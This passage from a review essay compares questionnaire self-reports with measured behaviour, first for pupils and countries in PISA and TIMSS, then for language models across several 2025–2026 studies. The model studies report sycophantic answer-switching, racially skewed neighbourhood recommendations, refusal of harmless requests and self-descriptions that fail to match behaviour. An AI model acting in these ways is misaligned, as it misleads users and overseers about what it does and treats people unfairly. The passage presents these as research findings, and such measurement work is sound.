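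The third study followed 1,278 students from 15 US charter schools to see who graduated from college within six years. All of them had rated their own grit and self-control, and 802 had also done a task in which they could either solve easy subtraction problems or play games and watch videos. The table gives odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that students with higher scores had higher odds of graduating.

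| Measure | Students in the same school | Comparison of schools |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported grit | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| Self-reported self-control | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| Subtraction task | 1.17 | 1.58 |

The questionnaires and the task were about equally good at predicting which students within a school would graduate. But an official who used the grit questionnaire to find the best schools would have tended to pick those with the lowest graduation rates. The task did not have this flaw, probably because counting solved problems requires no judgement about what hard work is.

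Fifteen schools is a small sample, and none of the three studies was an experiment, so the schools may have differed in other ways. The effect on any one student is also modest. Lira and colleagues estimate that having peers one standard deviation better academically lowers a self-rating by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. This can still reverse a comparison of schools, because school averages usually differ much less than individual students do, and averaging does not remove an error that all the students in a school share.

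In the one large experiment on the subject, researchers randomly assigned deskmates to 3,022 students in 195 classrooms and found no evidence that a deskmate's achievement affected a student's academic self-concept. But a deskmate is only one of many classmates and does not change how strictly the teacher marks, so this result seems weak evidence against an effect of the whole class.

However, comparison with others cannot fully explain the paradox between countries. If pupils judged themselves only against others in their own country, average self-concept would be about the same everywhere, and its correlation with achievement between countries would be near zero rather than negative. In PISA 2003, that correlation was -.20 across 41 countries and economies, which is hard to distinguish from zero. But the correlation for interest in mathematics was -.74, and it is less obvious why pupils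 would need to compare themselves with classmates to know whether they enjoy a subject.

### Answering habits and national culture

Pupils in different countries may also use the answer scale differently. Some people agree with most statements regardless of the content, and in PISA 2003 this habit seems to have been more common in lower-scoring countries. Pupils there tended to report both more interest in mathematics and more anxiety about it, and a greater liking for both competition and co-operation. All four could be real differences, but a general tendency to agree would be a simpler explanation.

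Extreme response style, the habit of choosing the ends of the scale, seems to matter less. Across countries in PISA 2006, it correlated only -.07 with science achievement, and adjusting for it with a statistical model barely changed the correlations between attitudes and achievement. Van de Gaer and colleagues attribute the negative relation between attitudes and achievement across countries partly to response styles and partly to differences in educational standards and norms.

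A third explanation is national culture. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede and his colleagues scored countries on long-term orientation, the extent to which a society emphasises values such as perseverance and thrift. In PISA 2012, countries with a stronger long-term orientation had higher mathematics scores, but their pupils reported lower self-concept, less interest and less belief that mathematics was useful. Holding long-term orientation constant shrank the country-level coefficient for self-concept from -.29 to -.10, for interest from -.35 to -.16 and for usefulness from -.42 to -.17, and none of the three was statistically significant after this adjustment.

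This does not mean that the paradox had disappeared. In TIMSS 2019, which had only 33 countries in the same analysis, the remaining coefficient for self-concept was -.21, with a 95% confidence interval from -.50 to .07, so the relation could still be substantially negative. Long-term orientation may also stand in for other things that East Asian countries share. We also cannot tell from this result whether pupils in these countries enjoy mathematics less, perhaps because they study it out of duty, or enjoy it as much as others but are more reluctant to say so.

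Comparing each country with itself over time can reduce these problems, because national answering habits probably change little in three years. The OECD did this for 2022 and 2025. Reading scores tended to fall more in countries where the share of students who called themselves curious about many things fell more. Changes over time therefore agreed with the differences between students, but not with the differences between countries.

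Standards can also shift within one group. Lira and colleagues describe a study in which people rated their interviewing skills before and after a training course. After the course, they also rated how good they had been at the start, and gave lower ratings than they had originally. The improvement calculated from these retrospective ratings was closer to what independent judges saw. The course had apparently improved people's interviewing and also raised the standard by which they judged themselves.

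### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person. Respondents rate this person on the same scale they use for the real subject of the questionnaire. Because everyone reads the same description, differences between the ratings should reflect differences in respondents' standards.

*Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* gives an example from PISA 2012, in which students stated how strongly they agreed that each of three imaginary teachers was concerned about students' learning. The first teacher sets mathematics homework every other day and always returns the answers before examinations. The second sets it once a week and always returns the answers before examinations. The third also sets it once a week but never returns the answers before examinations.

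In one version of the method, researchers replace a pupil's rating with its position among the same pupil's ratings of the vignettes. Three vignettes give seven positions, from 1 (below the worst imaginary teacher) to 7 (above the best), with even numbers for ties. Suppose two pupils each give their own teacher a 3 out of 4. The first pupil gave the imaginary teachers 1, 3 and 4, so her own teacher ties with the middle one and gets position 4. The second pupil is stricter and gave them 1, 2 and 3, so her own teacher ties with the best one and gets position 6.

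The correction works only if pupils everywhere understand the descriptions in the same way and judge the imaginary people by the standards they apply to real people. These conditions were hard to meet in PISA 2012, because researchers used two sets of vignettes, both about teachers, to adjust 12 scales, and a pupil who judges teachers strictly may not judge herself strictly.

*Comparisons of student perceptions of teachers performance in the classroom* (2018) used vignettes to adjust students' ratings of how well their teachers managed the class, and found that country averages then correlated substantially better with external variables. For some scales, the adjustment reportedly turns the country-level correlation with achievement from negative to positive. But *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* questions what the adjusted scores measure, because the 12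 scales group together differently after the adjustment.

Adjusting attitude scores with vignettes is also open to doubt when the criterion is a test score, because rating vignettes takes careful reading. A pupil who misreads them and puts the worst teacher above the best will get a misleading correction. If weak readers do this more often, the adjusted attitude score partly measures reading ability and could correlate with achievement for that reason alone.

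Adjusting for differing standards has less effect on personality results. *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries* (2012) found that people rated the vignettes fairly similarly across countries. Adjusting for the small differences barely changed the ranking of countries or how well it predicted objective criteria, so differing standards do not seem to explain that ranking. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* (Weiss and Roberts, 2018) tested 423 people in Rwanda and 143 in the Philippines. The adjustment made the scores more reliable, but the correlations between personality and life satisfaction hardly changed.

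### Runs of one model and comparisons of models

The worked example also applies to language models if A and B are two models instead of two countries, and the three pupils in each are three runs with different personas. The attitude is now the model's rating of its own carefulness, and the score comes from a separate test of careful work. Within each model, personas with higher self-ratings score higher on the test, with a correlation of +1. But on average, model B rates itself as more careful than model A and scores lower on the test.

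A developer choosing a persona for model A could rely on the within-model correlation, but a company that used it to choose between models A and B would buy the less careful one.

The correlation between self-ratings and behaviour could have one sign within a model and the opposite sign between models, because post-training can shift all of a model's self-ratings. If one developer rewards modest answers and another rewards confident ones, their models may rate themselves differently even if they behave alike. The shift is the same in every run of a model, so more runs will not reveal it.

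A single correlation across 30 runs from each of 25 models uses 750 data points, but it mixes the relation within models with the relation between models, as the -.23 in the example does. It also looks far more precise than it is as a comparison of models, because it includes only 25 of them.

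## Do questionnaires written for people predict what language models do?

In three studies, researchers gave language models questionnaires written for people and measured the models' behaviour separately. In all three, the answers predicted the behaviour poorly. However, the researchers made different comparisons, and a relation found in one kind of comparison may not hold in another, as with pupils and countries. A fourth team found a strong relation between questionnaire scores and generated text, but only when prompts told the models what personality to have.

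### Personality scores and behavioural tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire to 12 post-trained models, ranging from a small version of Alibaba's Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers had first compared six models before and after post-training. Post-training raised self-reported openness and agreeableness, lowered self-reported neuroticism, and reduced the variability of the answers by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation. Self-regulation also became related to the Big Five in much the same way as in people. From the answers alone, the questionnaires seemed to work well.

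The researchers then measured behaviour in five ways:

| Behaviour | What the model had to do | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn rewards and bad ones bring penalties | Willingness to take risks |
| Social bias | Match terms for two social groups, such as White and Black names, with words like "good" and "bad" | Strength of preference for either group |
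| Honesty about knowledge | Answer factual questions, half of them with invented entities added, and state its confidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Honesty on reflection | Review its answers and state its confidence again | Gap between the two confidence ratings |
| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after reading that the user disagrees | Whether it switched to the user's view |

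Psychologists have linked these behaviours to personality in people. For example, more extraverted people tend to take more risks, and people with better self-regulation tend to stereotype less.

Han and colleagues ran each model through the procedure 27 times, using three general system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation), three temperatures and three repetitions of each combination. They then estimated how the six trait scores were related to each behaviour. About 24% of the relations were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

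Among all the relations, significant or not, the share in the human direction ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. The share was higher for some larger models. It was between 43% and 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, the only model whose confidence interval excluded 50%. Qwen3's result could be luck, because if all 12 models were really at 50% and their results were independent, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one interval lying entirely above 50%. The fairly high shares for two other large models make luck a less convincing explanation. But the share counts a coefficient close to zero as much as a large one, so we can't tell from it how accurately Qwen3's self-reports predict its behaviour.

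### Relations that run the other way

A questionnaire can predict a model's behaviour even when the relation runs in the opposite direction to the one found in people. Suppose that a model tends to turn over fewer cards in a risk-taking task when it rates itself as more extraverted, with a correlation of -.60. Han and colleagues would count this as a mismatch. But anyone who knew about the relation could use the questionnaire to account for 36% of the variance in risk-taking, which is more than most attitude scales account for in mathematics marks. Similarly, countries' average interest in mathematics predicted their PISA scores well, although countries with higher interest tended to score lower.

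Some of the self-reports in this study were probably related to behaviour, since 24% of the relations were significant at the usual threshold. If none of the self-reports were related to behaviour, we would expect about 5%.

We cannot interpret a model's scores the way research on people interprets human scores. A developer who learns that a model scores high on self-regulation has no good reason to expect it to stereotype less. A reversed relation would be useful only if the developer knew in advance that it was reversed, and the direction differed between models and tasks without much of a pattern.

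The figures for individual models are also weaker evidence against the questionnaires than they look, because they come from comparing runs of the same model that differed only in a general system prompt, the temperature and chance. A model with a perfectly stable personality would get the same scores on every run, so those scores could not predict anything. Post-training had already removed much of the variation. Results like these could therefore arise even if the questionnaires ranked the 12 models perfectly. When the researchers pooled runs from several models, the relations were just as mixed, but pooling blends differences between runs with differences between models.

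### Sexism, racism and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three established questionnaires and compared the models, counting each as one respondent. One questionnaire measures sexism, and another measures symbolic racism, a prejudice based on the belief that Black people violate American values such as discipline and hard work. The third measures how much a respondent values care, fairness, loyalty to a group, authority and purity.

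To check reliability, Jung and colleagues altered the prompts and counted how many answers stayed the same. Averaged over all models and questionnaires, about 90% stayed the same when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon, 61% when the item was reworded, and 62% when the answer options were reversed. People also change some answers when the wording changes, and most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 144 Americans. But reversing the options has little effect on people. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google, kept every answer on the racism scale when the punctuation changed and none when the options were reversed, which suggests that it was choosing by position in the list. The researchers describe the overall reliability as moderate.

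The scales correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (.47). Models that valued authority more tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (.43). Those that valued fairness more tended to score lower on hostile sexism (-.37). All three correlations fall short of the size needed for statistical significance with 17 models, about .48, so these results are less firm than the researchers suggest.

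The researchers then gave the models everyday tasks. To test for sexism, they had each model write 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, with matching ages and occupations. They counted words that earlier studies had linked to letters for men (about leadership, talent and excellence) or for women (about warmth and diligence). A score of 1 meant no difference between the two sets of letters, and the models scored from 1.42 to 1.75.

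In the test for racism, a user who gave their race as white or Black said they were moving to one of ten large American cities and asked the model to recommend five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. The researchers scored the neighbourhoods on an index of seven indicators, including income, rent and unemployment, and compared the average scores for white and Black users. All the models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users, although the gap in average scores ranged from a negligible 0.01 to 3.21.

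For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who keeps underperforming. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the value in question, and it agreed with human judges on 88 of 100 answers.

The correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were negative for sexism and racism, and negative or weakly positive for the moral values, although Jung and colleagues had expected positive ones. Models with lower racism scores, for example, tended to show a larger gap between white and Black users. The researchers suggest that direct questions about sensitive opinions trigger a model's safety training while a request for a reference letter does not, and recommend adapting questionnaires to models.

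Model size might also explain the result for racism. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the neighbourhood gap rose with model size, from 0.86 to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21. Within a family, larger models also tended to score lower on the racism scale. Larger models probably encode more information about which neighbourhoods are prosperous and who lives there, and they are probably better at recognising and rejecting racist statements. Gemma 3 1B, which had the gap of 0.01, may encode too little about Chicago or Houston to discriminate. If size explains both measures, the negative correlation does not show that a model's self-report is directly related to its behaviour, and a buyer could learn as much from the model's size.

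The measure of sexism is flawed because its list of "warm" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". The sentence "I recommend her for her talent" contains two warm words, while "I recommend him for his talent" contains one. Two letters that differed only in their pronouns would count as biased, so part of every model's score probably comes from English grammar. Random variation between runs is a smaller problem. Each score is an average over five runs, and judging by how much the runs differed, these averages have a reliability of about .8.

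The behavioural comparison had only 16 models, because one could not follow the task instructions. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about .50 to be distinguishable from zero, so the weak correlations for morality are compatible with a modest positive relation. The results for racism are more worrying, because a company that used the questionnaire to screen out racist models would have tended to keep the ones that steered Black users towards poorer neighbourhoods.

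### Answers to ordinary users

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their responses to everyday queries. The study used 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, internet forums and an advice column, each with five prepared answers. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in questionnaires about their values and personality and rated how similar each answer was to their own thinking. An answer counted as expressing a value, such as benevolence, or a Big Five trait if people's similarity ratings correlated at least .30 with their questionnaire scores for that value or trait.

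Song and colleagues then measured the probability that each of eight open models assigned to each prepared answer. If a model assigned higher probabilities to benevolent answers than to answers expressing a desire for power, benevolence ranked above power in its profile. This gave each model one ranking of ten values and five traits from its answers to users, and another from its questionnaire answers. The table gives the average rank correlations across the eight models.

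| Comparison | Ten values | Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | .74 | .77 |
| Long questionnaire and answers to users | .31 | .26 |
| Short questionnaire and answers to users | .28 | .11 |

The two versions of a questionnaire agreed fairly well with each other but poorly with the answers to users. In people, the questionnaires and the prepared answers are related. Participants whose data the researchers had set aside for testing gave higher similarity ratings to answers that fitted their own questionnaire profiles.

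Results for single models varied widely, especially for the five traits, because swapping two items in a ranking of five can change it a lot. For Qwen3 235B, the exception in the study of behavioural tasks, answers to users correlated .90 with the long personality questionnaire but only .05 with the short one. These results are too inconsistent to conclude that the model describes itself more accurately than the others do.

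The measure of behaviour has its own problems. Song and colleagues tested whether items meant to measure the same thing had similar scores. In the long questionnaires, the intended value explained 53% of the differences between item scores and the intended trait explained 49%, compared with 23% and 9% expected by chance. In the answers to users, neither explained more than expected by chance. The models may have no consistent values when they give advice, or their values may be hard to detect because the probability of a prepared answer also depends on its phrasing and length. In the second case, correlations with any questionnaire would be weaker.

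Some evidence suggests that the behavioural measure is not just noise. Questionnaires and answers still differed after adjusting for length. The researchers also compared four models before and after post-training. They measured how similar the changes were using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two patterns of change are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. Post-training changed the values expressed in answers to users in much the same way in all four models (.78 on average). Within each model, those changes did not resemble the changes in the questionnaire profile (-.10). Post-training therefore seems to affect both the values a model reports and how it answers users, but in different ways.

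### Items reworded to hide what they measure

Models may answer the questionnaires consistently because they recognise what an item is about. "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness. A question about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend can also involve agreeableness, but much less obviously.

Song and colleagues first asked models whether each item measured a given value or trait. They scored the replies with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct matches or reports false ones. Average F1 was between .69 and .83 for the four questionnaires and .09 for the prepared answers to users.

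They then rewrote all 84 items in the long questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the share of variance explained by the intended trait fell from 49% to 24%, dropping in all eight models. On the values questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, but it dropped in only five models and the change was not statistically significant. The rewriting also disguised the values less well, since recognition fell from .70 to .63, compared with .85 to .68 for personality.

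A reworded item can be narrower than the original as well as harder to recognise. For example, many talkative people stop talking when everyone else does. People's answers might therefore also lose some consistency, and the experiment would be more convincing if people had answered the same reworded items. Still, agreement between questionnaire answers and answers to users increased after the rewording, which would be surprising if the new items were simply worse.

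Post-training appears to strengthen the effect of recognition. On the original values questionnaire, the intended value explained 42% of the variance before post-training and 61% after it. On the reworded version, it explained 45% both before and after. With only four pairs of models, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that models learn to respond consistently to familiar words such as "forgiving" rather than acquiring a consistent character.

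### Personalities set by a prompt

The best evidence in favour of questionnaires comes from Serapio-García and colleagues' experiment with social-media posts. They wrote prompts that set one Big Five trait at one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "talkative" or "anxious" and qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely". They combined these prompts with 50 short self-descriptions to make 2,250 personas. Four models, including GPT-4o, took on each persona to complete a 300-item personality questionnaire and, separately, to write social-media posts. A program that estimates personality from text then rated the posts.

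Questionnaire scores correlated .67 on average with the ratings of the posts, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. The trait level requested in the prompt also correlated with the ratings, at .68 to .82 depending on the model. When the prompt asked for extremely high neuroticism, Google's largest model wrote posts with many words like "hate", "depressed" and "stressed". When asked for extremely low neuroticism, it wrote about happiness and relaxing.

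This is much better evidence than a correlation between two questionnaires, because a separate program rated the text. A company that wants a cheerful, talkative chatbot could reasonably use a questionnaire as a quick check that the model has adopted that character.

But the relation may not extend to behaviour that is less like self-description. Han and colleagues gave 12 models an agreeable persona, then tested how well self-reported agreeableness and sycophancy each predicted whether the persona was in the prompt. For self-reported agreeableness the regression coefficient was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher made the odds that the persona was present about 52 times as high. For sycophancy the coefficient was 0.03, so the odds hardly changed. The researchers wrote the persona in three ways, and the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from -0.05 to 0.32, so one version may have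 had a small effect. A persona with strong self-regulation also changed the models' self-reports but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

The two sets of results are compatible. Writing a post as an anxious person requires information about how anxious people describe themselves, and so does filling in the questionnaire. Changing an answer to a moral dilemma doesn't depend on that information in the same way. An agreeable person might also politely keep to her own view, and a question about changing one's answer might be a fairer test than a broad trait score.

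Demographic personas produced a similar contrast. Song and colleagues told seven models to adopt an age group, gender, political orientation or level of education, and compared the changes in their values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. The cosine similarity was .60 on the long values questionnaire and -.03 in the answers to users. For people aged 20 to 39, it was .95 and -.26 respectively. The models could report a young adult's values very well, but the kind of advice they favoured did not reflect those values.

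Scores obtained with personas also may not measure the usual five traits. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that, unlike people's answers, models' answers under personality prompts did not separate clearly into five independent factors.

Even if they did, validity under personas would not establish validity for the default model, meaning the model without an assigned character. In the experiment with posts, the same words in the prompt influenced both the questionnaire answers and the posts, and the default model has no such common cause. If the level set by the prompt correlated .85 with the questionnaire score and .75 with the rating of the posts, and nothing else connected the score and the rating, they would still correlate at .85 × .75 = .64, close to the .67 that the researchers found. This rough calculation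 shows that a model with no personality of its own could produce the result just by following instructions in both tasks.

The personas also covered each trait from one extreme to the other. Default chatbots probably differ much less, since their developers mostly want them to be helpful and polite. Correlations usually shrink when respondents are more alike. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, claims validity only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

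The experiment with posts has 2,250 personas for each model, but only four models, which is too few for a comparison of default chatbots.

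## Does a questionnaire written for language models predict better?

The questionnaires in the previous section ask about human traits and attitudes, which may not describe well how language models differ. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives the example of "I like to go to parties", a typical personality item that a chatbot can rate from 1 to 5 although it cannot go to a party. If such items describe nothing that varies between models, the scores will not predict behaviour, even if models can describe themselves accurately. In that case, a questionnaire about things that models do, such as adding disclaimers, should predict behaviour better.

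### How well the Big Five fits models

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, assessed five Big Five questionnaires for content validity, or how well the items suit what they are meant to measure. The original items, written for people, were not good enough for models, but adapted versions could be. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, so the scores are unlikely to predict how the models' behaviour differs.

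The questionnaire also did not separate the five traits. Factor analysis finds groups of items, called factors, whose answers rise and fall together. Big Five questionnaires usually produce five factors in people, but in the models four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. Zierahn and colleagues also found that post-training shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. This may help to explain the merger, because if post-training moves some models further than others towards describing themselves as good assistants, their scores on all the desirable traits will rise together.

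The same researchers had argued for a similar conclusion in *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026). They listed six defining characteristics of personality and found that models' answers to personality tests did not fully meet any of them.

However, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that differences between models explained a substantial part of the variation in questionnaire answers. Profiles from repeated questionnaires consistently contained information about which model had answered, although models were harder to recognise across languages than within one. Models could differ consistently in how they use the answer scale rather than in their traits, so this is not necessarily a contradiction.

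### A habit of choosing high or low numbers

Meyer and colleagues tested this possibility by giving a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 post-trained models and comparing them with 20,993 people. For each trait, roughly half the items describe someone high in it and half describe someone low in it. For example, a nervous person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Before any ratings are reversed, respondents with higher average ratings on the first kind of item should therefore have lower averages on the second.

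The two averages correlated between -.69 and -.82 in people, depending on the trait, but between +.61 and +.81 in models. Models that gave high ratings to statements about worrying also tended to give high ratings to statements about staying calm.

A simple statistical model assumes that a rating depends on a trait, a response habit and noise. In this model, the habit's share of the differences between respondents is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two averages. For neuroticism, r was .68 in language models, which gives a share of 84%, and -.82 in people, which gives 9%. Across all five traits, the habit accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between language models. Some tended to choose high numbers and others low ones, so the habit was not just a tendency to agree with whoever is asking.

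The habit can also make a questionnaire look reliable. The researchers compared 29 scales and tasks, including measures of risk-taking. Internal consistency (alpha) was between .85 and .96 when all or nearly all the items pointed the same way, but fell to about zero when the items were balanced. The habit was weaker in commercial models than in openly available ones, but still stronger than in the average person.

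A questionnaire written for models could therefore fail to predict their behaviour either because the models cannot describe it or because their answers depend too little on the content of the items.

### A questionnaire about what models do

Contreras started with 12 kinds of behaviour that earlier research had found to vary between models, including agreeing too readily with users, refusing harmless requests, hedging and giving unrequested detail. The questionnaire had 300 items. For each kind of behaviour, there were 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and five scenarios with a choice of four responses. The statements described observable habits, such as "I tend to end responses with a caveat or disclaimer", and avoided words such as "feel" and "enjoy".

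The respondents were 25 models from 17 developers, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new session. A factor analysis of the 240 statements, using the first 15 runs, kept 100 of them in five groups. Contreras named the groups after reading the items:

| Scale | Items | Alpha | What a high score is meant to indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
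| Responsiveness | 29 | .972 | Adapts to the user and engages with the request |
| Deference | 26 | .974 | Stays within the request and withholds judgement |
| Guardedness | 16 | .936 | Is cautious and declines doubtful requests |
| Boldness | 10 | .930 | Is original, confident and opinionated |
| Verbosity | 19 | .940 | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of help |

The other 15 runs gave almost the same five groups. But all the runs used the same 25 models, so this only shows that the models answer consistently. A stricter test measured how well five factors reproduced all the relations among the items, and the fit was poor. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, the more lenient of two methods gave .646, while the study's plan required more than .90. An automatic rule for choosing the number of factors gave 19, most of them small and hard to interpret.

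None of the five scales correlated significantly with a Big Five trait after correction for multiple comparisons, so the new questionnaire was not simply the old one reworded. More surprisingly, the statements and the scenarios ranked the models in unrelated ways for the same kind of behaviour, with an average correlation of -.07. For example, a model's self-report about hedging depended on whether it rated statements about hedging or chose a response to a described situation.

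### What the five scales measure

Contreras wrote about half the statements in reverse to guard against response habits, but the scales lost this protection after the factor analysis because the published key scores every item on a given scale in the same direction. A model scores high on responsiveness by disagreeing with all 29 statements, and high on verbosity by agreeing with all 19.

Some statements with opposite meanings count towards the same score in the same direction. A model gets a higher responsiveness score for disagreeing with "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and for disagreeing that it follows instructions exactly as stated. It gets a higher boldness score for agreeing that it speaks plainly without qualifying language, and that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. It is hard to see what behaviour these scores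 could describe other than a preference for one end of the answer scale.

A response habit cannot be the whole explanation, because a single habit would probably have produced one large factor rather than five. But it seems to have had some influence, since three of the ten correlations between the scales were sizeable, and all three had the sign that a habit of agreeing or disagreeing would produce. Responsiveness and deference, on which disagreeing raises the score, correlated .43, and each correlated about -.6 with one of the scales on which agreeing raises it. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may have inflated the alphas. Given the results for other questionnaires, an alpha above .93 is little reassurance.

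### Comparing the answers with ratings by people

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each scale. One user wants a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence, another plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes, and a third asks when the Roman Empire fell. Each model answered each request five times, which gave 2,500 samples of behaviour.

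A group of 151 people rated 300 of these samples, and a panel of three models, acting as judges, rated all 2,500. No judge rated a model from its own developer. Each rater judged a sample on five statements, one per scale. The statement for guardedness, for instance, was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked". The study then compared the models' average ratings with their questionnaire scores:

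| Scale | Self-report and people (95% interval) | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 (-.21 to .46) | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | -.10 (-.54 to .23) | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | -.14 (-.49 to .16) | -.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 (-.33 to .47) | -.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 (-.18 to .70) | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 (-.07 to .18) | .13 | .51 |

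Self-reports and people's ratings shared about 16% of their variance for verbosity, but only 1% to 3% for each of the other four scales. People's ratings agreed much more closely with those of model judges, so there were real differences in behaviour for a good questionnaire to predict. Unreliability in people's ratings meant that even a perfect questionnaire could have correlated with them at no more than .55 to .78, depending on the scale, but four of the five correlations were far below that limit.

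The Deference scale had little chance of predicting behaviour because every model averaged below 2 out of 5 on it, meaning they all agreed with most of its statements. Most developers would want their models to agree with statements such as "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question".

Self-reported verbosity predicted behaviour best. Its correlation of .40 would be respectable for an attitude scale in education, and it rises to about .71 after correction for measurement error. However, the scores were barely related to the number of words a model wrote (.12). They were somewhat more closely related to the number of disclaimers (.26) and offers of further help (.35), which makes sense because the items ask more about these additions than about length.

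Much of the .40, the best result for any of the five scales, also seems to depend on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano rated itself 3.7 standard deviations below the average for verbosity, and people rated it 1.8 below. Among the other 24 models, the published scores correlate at only about .1. When Contreras repeated the analysis leaving out one developer at a time, the lowest correlation was .20.

Guardedness looks like the worst failure, because people rated it more reliably than any other behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it far below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below average, but people rated it as one of the most guarded. An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness, which disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring error.

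But the questionnaire and the raters may not have been judging the same thing. Only six of the 16 guardedness items concern refusing or being careful with doubtful requests; others cover, for example, whether the model is functional rather than personable. A rater could also say that a model "held back" when its answer was merely short or thin. People tended to give lower guardedness ratings to models that used more phrases such as "I can't" or "consult a doctor" (-.42). Contreras takes this as a sign that counting phrases is a bad measure of refusal, but it might equally mean that the ratings were a bad measure of caution.

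The choice of requests also matters, because a question about the fall of the Roman Empire gives a model little to be guarded about. On the four requests meant to bring out guardedness, self-reports correlated .35 with people's ratings, but the interval ran from -.05 to .62, and the typical model had only seven ratings on these requests. For responsiveness, the correlation fell from .18 to -.42 when only its own four requests were counted, which is a good reason not to trust either four-request figure very far.

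### Why model judges can mislead

On the responsiveness scale, models' self-reports correlate only .18 with people's ratings of the same models, but .53 with model judges' ratings. The second correlation is slightly stronger than the one between mathematics self-efficacy and mathematics scores in PISA 2003. A developer who used only model judges because human raters cost too much might well conclude that the questionnaire works.

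One possible reason is that post-training has taught the judges and the models they rate a similar idea of what a helpful assistant is like. A model that describes itself in those terms may also write in a way that other models rate as helpful, while people look for something else. The correlation rose to .67 when length, formatting and exclamation marks were held constant, which counts against the alternative explanation that judges and self-reports both reflect such surface features.

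Model judges share some habits. Their ratings of verbosity correlated .87 with the number of words in the answers, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Adding more judges does not remove a shared habit, just as averaging over the pupils in a school does not remove a standard they all share. High agreement among the judges does not show that their ratings are free of shared habits, because those habits contribute to the agreement.

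Contreras offers only weak evidence for a shared bias about responsiveness. The difference between .53 and .18 was statistically significant (p = .042), but would not have been after correction for testing five scales. If self-reports, people and judges all reflected a single underlying quality and nothing else connected them, self-reports and people should correlate at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed .18 is lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be chance. The .53 also conflicts with the scores for each model in the paper's appendix, where self-reported responsiveness correlates about .24 with the judges' ratings and about the same with people's. The bias is still plausible enough to justify checking model judges against people.

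### Whether the objection survives

Contreras concludes that borrowed human traits cannot explain the gap between self-report and behaviour, because the gap remained when the questions were about models' own habits. The average correlation supports this, since even the upper end of its interval, .18, is low. The evidence for any one scale is much weaker, because with 25 models a correlation must be at least about .40 to be distinguishable from zero. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of that size would take about 50 models. The 25 models are also not fully independent, because several come from the same developers and probably share training data and methods.

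Twenty requests are also a small sample of what chatbots do, and a different twenty might have ranked the models differently. The main analysis does not test whether the new questionnaire predicts behaviour better than the old one. The 25 models answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire too, but the study compares those scores with the new scales rather than with the behaviour ratings.

The objection therefore still holds in a narrower form. Self-reports did not predict behaviour even when statements about disclaimers and refusals replaced items like "I like to go to parties". But the factor analysis combined the new statements into broad scales. The responsiveness scale, for example, has 29 items from seven of the 12 original kinds of behaviour. Pupils' self-concept in a subject predicts their achievement in it much better than their general self-concept does, and broad scales may have hidden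 a similar difference in models.

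## Do questions about one specific behaviour predict it?

Social psychologists who study attitudes and behaviour also concluded that specific questions predict better than general ones, after decades of disappointing results.

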